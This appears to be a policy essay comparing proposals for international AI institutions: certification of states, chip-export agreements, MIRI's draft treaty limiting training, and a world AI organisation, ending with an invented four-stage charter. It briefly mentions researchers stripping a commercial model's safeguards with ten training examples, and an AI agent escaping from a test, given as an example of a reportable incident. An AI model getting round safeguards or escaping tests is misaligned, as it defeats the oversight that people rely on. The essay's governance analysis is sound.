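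*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and co-authors, proposes four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists know about the risks and benefits, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards for the most advanced models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. An AI Safety Project would speed up research on reducing the risks. The paper notes that politics could distort the commission's work and that the safety researchers would need access to companies' models.

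If the four bodies are separate, a dispute over inspections need not stop the scientific work. Two already have rough counterparts, since the UN's new panel assesses the science and the network of government institutes does some joint research. But separation can also make it harder to get countries to accept inspections. The IAEA could ask for them in the 1950s because it had help with reactors to offer in return. A standards organisation with nothing to offer could not make the same bargain unless the Collaborative agreed to supply only the countries that met the standards.

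### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out the idea of jurisdictional certification in detail. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Their International AI Organization would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation writes minimum standards for how states oversee civilian AI, in consultation with regulators and companies.
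2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
3. The state's own regulator supervises the companies. A state without the necessary staff can ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but must punish violations itself.
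4. The organisation examines the state's laws and its regulator's work, and grants or refuses a certificate.
5. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips.

In a stronger version, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, and each government hopes another will do it. Under this version, the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government that didn't want to impose them would have to change its law.

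The stronger version could also collapse, because the departure of one important state could lead others to leave, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that meeting the standards costs a country $40 million a year and that its AI companies make $60 million a year in profit in certified markets. The country gains by joining. If a large market that provided $25 million of that profit then left, the remaining $35 million would no longer cover the cost, and the country would have a reason to leave too.

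The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to write its software. Trager and colleagues concede that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. Certified states would probably have to rely on importers' declarations, backed by fines for false ones, and concentrate enforcement on companies that sell access to models directly.

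Leaving inspections to national regulators only partly protects industrial secrets, because whoever writes the standards has to know something about the latest methods. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing, a compute threshold would be ten times too high, and a government that explained why it should be lowered might reveal the method to a rival. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, whose members can share intelligence privately with the director general and a few staff. A state could also recommend a stricter standard without giving its reasons, but China and the United States would be unlikely to accept unexplained recommendations from each other.

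The organisation's board would reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Other states, technical experts and civil society would also have seats. Trager and colleagues doubt that it should be a UN agency, because the major powers' interests differ more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They suggest it could instead be an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private groups.

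Their design is more developed than their evidence that certification works. They report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but also that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. They credit ICAO's system with a fall in accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a huge increase in passengers. But aircraft also improved greatly over those 75 years, and the comparison does not separate the effect of better aircraft from the effect of the rules.

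### Chips for states that accept inspection

Belfield proposes four institutions. National regulators would come first, requiring risk assessments before large training runs and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise their rules, monitor compliance by companies and data centres as well as states, and help more countries benefit from AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency. A partnership of companies and governments, led by the United States, would eventually carry out frontier training for the allies.

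The agency would grow in five phases. Government institutes would first test new models, then build up their network, and in the third phase agree on safeguards at AI summits. In the fourth they would begin to monitor compliance, mostly remotely, and in the fifth they would try out audits and inspections of data centres. Governments have roughly completed the first two phases, but the third stalled when they failed to set the risk thresholds they had promised for the Paris summit. Technical cooperation continued without those thresholds, which suggests that progress on tests does not by itself lead governments to agree on limits.

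Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield takes this rule from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. He argues that chips are easier to control in one respect, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear items. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cut off from new ones could not rely on a stockpile for long.

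Smuggling would weaken the agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, more than a sixth of the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The paper also argues that restrictions push users towards unsupervised suppliers unless governments offer a supervised alternative.

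Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and Western fears of spying. He points out that the controls already deny China the best chips, so the agreement would at least offer it a way to get them again. But China would probably prefer to build its own chips, because joining would mean admitting inspectors from an agency its rivals had founded, in exchange for supplies those rivals could cut off again.

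### A training limit from the start

The most demanding design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks) could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards it, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty articles include specific numbers, which makes the design easier to examine than most.

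The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025, and people have downloaded copies of many of them. The draft therefore bans further training of older models above 10^23 operations.

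Under a proposal by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site. Each government would have 120 days to find and register these chips. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so the rule would affect many organisations that have never trained a frontier model. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to make secret training too slow to be useful. They estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, 10^24 would take nearly two years.

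Better training methods would gradually make these limits less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations would be as productive in a little over four years as one of 10^24 is today, because 3^4.2 is about 100. Developers could then reach the forbidden level of capability without seeking approval.

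For this reason, the draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But research is harder to inspect than chips, which can be counted, because a researcher can develop an idea without leaving much evidence. Governments could also abuse the power to question scientists about their work.

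The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the agreement. They would pay its regular budget and appoint its director-general, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. The council would also approve challenge inspections, and it would act only by consensus. Read literally, the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The chemical weapons treaty makes inspections much harder to block.

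Under the draft, inspectors would have supervised, logged access to training code and data, and could not take storage devices away. Developers would still have to show their methods to officials from a rival power. If a state broke the rules, or an outsider pursued superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. That might deter a secret project, but it could also start a conflict with a country that had never accepted the agreement.

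Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They say the political will is lacking, and they include a staged route that begins with confidence-building and transparency. They differ from gradualists mainly in treating the early stages as preparation for a halt they already think necessary.

### A world organisation with a technology fund

In July 2026 Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, published a design for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* The design builds on China's proposal for an organisation of that name but is Huang's own, not the Chinese government's charter. States would first sign a framework convention, then add protocols with stricter duties as they agreed on them. One protocol could set up a shared pool of computing power and another a facility to evaluate frontier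 models, each with its own voting rules.

Every state would have an equal vote in the organisation's main assembly, and expert committees would help write safety standards. Advanced members would pay into a fund to transfer technology to poorer ones. Companies that wanted a licence for a high-risk system developed with public money would have to share some of the technology. This offers developing countries more than a promise of consultation. But if ten advanced states paid for the fund and 140 others shared the benefits, the ten could lose every vote on how to spend it. Requiring separate majorities of developed and developing countries, as the ozone treaty does, would give both groups some protection.

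Huang, like Trager and colleagues, would leave military AI to other treaties. This makes agreement easier, and a civilian regime could provide practice for a military one. But the rules would then not cover the projects rival governments fear most, and a state could move a forbidden training run into a military laboratory.

The table compares the four detailed designs. Some of the entries, especially on who pays, are inferences from how each design divides the work.

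| | State certification | Agency with chip agreement | Training limit | World organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States, which license companies | States, and companies through national law | States and everyone in their territory | States, for civil AI |
| Who inspects | National regulators; the organisation assesses the states | National institutes, later the agency | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical staff | A treaty body |
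| Who votes | A board with seats for leading AI states and others | Governments, at summits to begin with | The United States and China, each with a veto | All members equally in the assembly |
| Who pays | Mostly national regulators | Governments, through their own institutes at first | Council members | Advanced states pay for the fund |
| What members gain | Trade, and help with regulation | Advanced chips and shared benefits | Assurance that rivals have stopped | Technology, computing power and a vote |
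| How secrets are protected | Foreign officials stay out of companies | Remote checks that do not reveal the work | Supervised access with records | Not specified |
| What follows a breach | Loss of certificate and trade | Loss of chip supplies | Sanctions, then disruption | Treaty enforcement, not yet defined |
| What comes first | An agreed structure, perhaps among a few states | Joint tests of models | Transparency measures | A framework convention |

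### The dispute over order

Writers who want binding rules early argue that AI will advance faster than an organisation can mature. The IAEA took more than a decade to settle its standard inspection agreement. If the compute used for frontier training keeps doubling every six months, it will grow about a thousandfold during five years of negotiation. In that time, countries will buy more chips and may build secret data centres. Scher and colleagues add that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control everyone who runs a copy.

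They also doubt that restraint can last without a shared obligation. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause supports this argument. Rivals also would not believe each other's voluntary declarations of chips, so an honest state would get little credit.

A crisis may give governments only a short chance to act. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously considered international control of nuclear technology, an idea they would normally have dismissed. So advocates of binding rules have good reason to write treaty texts in advance. But having a text ready does not resolve conflicts of interest between the states that would have to sign it, which is why the Baruch Plan of 1946 failed.

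Gradualists reply that governments do not yet agree on the danger. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint. Verification methods are not ready either, since inspectors can count declared chips but cannot yet prove what a large cluster used them for. If nobody can check compliance with a binding limit, careless states could exceed it while careful states kept to it.

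The differences between the designs show how easily early rules could also lock in the wrong measure. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example of when a model should need a licence. A year later, Belfield used 10^26 as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed banning everything above 10^24, the same number Trager and colleagues had used for licensing. All three thresholds are also far above the computing needed to make an existing model more dangerous. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

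States could reduce that risk by making the reporting of large training runs their only binding obligation and setting the threshold in an annex. The disagreement about how dangerous AI is would be harder to overcome. The speed of AI development is a reason to want strict rules soon, but unwilling governments can still refuse to sign them.

Some writers would start with a club of willing governments, as in Belfield's proposal for institutions among allies. Trager and colleagues would let a small group begin while broader talks continue, partly because this alternative might make the broader group more willing to agree. Allies would also find it easier to share secrets. Hatz notes the objection that clubs of advanced states can deepen global inequality, a complaint that countries without nuclear weapons have long made about the nuclear regime.

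It matters more which advanced states join. According to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters and China about 15 per cent. A club of the United States and its allies could therefore cover up to 85 per cent, but its members would be reluctant to stop training while China continued. A club of only the United States and China would cover about 90 per cent, but they trust each other least. The remaining countries have about 10 per cent. They could still set conditions for access to their markets, and some of them supply essential equipment to chipmakers. But they would be unlikely to withhold it from the United States, because several depend on it for their defence.

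With parallel tracks, talks between Washington and Beijing could fail without stopping the joint tests or a market club. But governments would have to keep the tracks connected. Hatz reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. If technical cooperation made companies more confident while talks on limits made no progress, an agreement on limits could become more urgent.

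### Existing bodies and the nuclear comparison

Huw Roberts and his co-authors would rather strengthen the organisations that already work on AI than build a powerful new one. The review *International AI Institutions* lists several ways to do this, such as adding an AI committee to the G20 or extending the work of UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications. These bodies already have members, staff and procedures, so governments could start sooner and negotiate less. The review also reports Roberts's objection to copying the UN's climate panel, which governments set up only after almost two decades of joint scientific assessments. The UN has since created an AI panel without such a long preparation, and its first reports will show whether his objection was right.

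Existing bodies could probably handle common tests and incident reports, but none of them has the right to enter AI data centres for inspections. Giving one that right would take as much political agreement as creating a new inspectorate, because a government that opposed a new inspectorate would have the same reasons to oppose giving its powers to an existing body.

According to Hatz, critics of an "IAEA for AI" reject the comparison because AI is useful throughout the economy, private companies lead its development and software is hard to detect. They also say that experts disagree about AI's risks, whereas the danger of a nuclear bomb is plain. Belfield replies that companies need enormous, visible data centres to train frontier models, and that joint testing can provide the missing evidence about risk. He is right about training, but his answer does not cover models that are stolen, or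 modified with little compute, after they have been trained.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against any AI agreement that would make one country's lead permanent. Asking which part of the nuclear regime a design borrows is more useful than asking whether AI resembles nuclear weapons.

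### A four-stage charter, as an illustration

The following charter combines parts of these designs. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are invented. Members would adopt a non-binding charter for the first two stages, with draft protocols for certification and inspection attached from the beginning. A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, but every state would know what the later stages contained before joining the first.

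| Stage | What members do | Condition for moving on | Clause that carries the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Laboratories test the same models without seeing each other's results | Three laboratories agree on 90% of verdicts in two rounds, or 18 months pass | Automatic start unless a third of members object |
| Incident reporting and peer review | States report serious incidents and review each other's regulators | Reviewers have assessed every member with a frontier developer | Certification protocol opens and binds those that ratify it |
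| Certification | Assessors certify states, and members restrict trade with the others | Inspectors find hidden chips in nine of ten trials | Inspection protocol opens, with a minimum share of world compute |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit sites at random and on suspicion | Inspections work for a year without serious obstruction | Adjustment clause allows binding limits on training |

In the first stage, governments would pay for their own laboratories, and richer members would fund a computing centre for the rest. Developers would gain from taking part because members would accept one another's test results, so developers would not have to repeat tests in every country. The proposal sets an 18-month deadline because incident reporting does not depend on perfect tests. Without a deadline, a member that disliked reporting could delay it by disputing the test results.

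In the second stage, a state would have 72 hours to report any incident on an agreed list, such as an AI agent escaping from a test. The secretariat would publish the names of states that reported late, but keep dangerous technical details confidential. Like FATF's assessors, peer reviewers would judge regulators on their actions as well as their laws. If a member with a frontier developer refused its review, the others could still open the certification protocol after two years.

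The certification protocol would take effect once its parties accounted for a quarter of world spending on AI services. A group without the United States or China could probably reach that share. Countries that did not ratify could remain in the first two stages, but their developers would face restrictions in certified markets. The secretariat would assign assessors by lottery, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

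An annex would list the compute thresholds and required tests. Members could change them by a two-thirds vote that included a majority of the members with frontier developers and a majority of those without. The charter would adopt Scher and colleagues' idea of letting the director-general tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, with the change expiring after 30 days unless members confirmed it.

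Before the inspection stage, volunteer hosts would hide chips at ten sites and inspectors would try to find them. Inspectors who could detect hidden chips only 60 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding them at nine or more sites (10 × 0.6^9 × 0.4 + 0.6^10). The trials should include at least one site in each of two rival states, because allies may be too polite to test the procedure properly.

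The inspection protocol would then need ratification by states that together hold more than 85 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. On the figures above, it could not start without both the United States and China. A two-thirds requirement would let the United States and its allies begin without China, but the United States would still have a veto. Giving both countries a veto is a serious drawback, but it probably reflects their positions, since neither would accept limits on training while the other stayed outside. Certification would continue among its members in the meantime.

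Once the protocol was in force, the inspectorate would choose most of its sites at random. Hosts could use managed access, as at chemical plants, to protect their secrets. A challenge inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the members, excluding the suspected state, voted against it. A state that refused entry would lose its certificate and its access to members' chips until it let the inspectors in. Members could adopt binding limits on training only after a year of working inspections, when each had some reason to believe it would notice cheating.

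The protocol could not force a government to sign or to stay, but it could require a year's notice of withdrawal and keep inspectors in place during that year. A state that wanted to leave and train a forbidden model would then have to give notice or expel the inspectors, and either would warn the other states.
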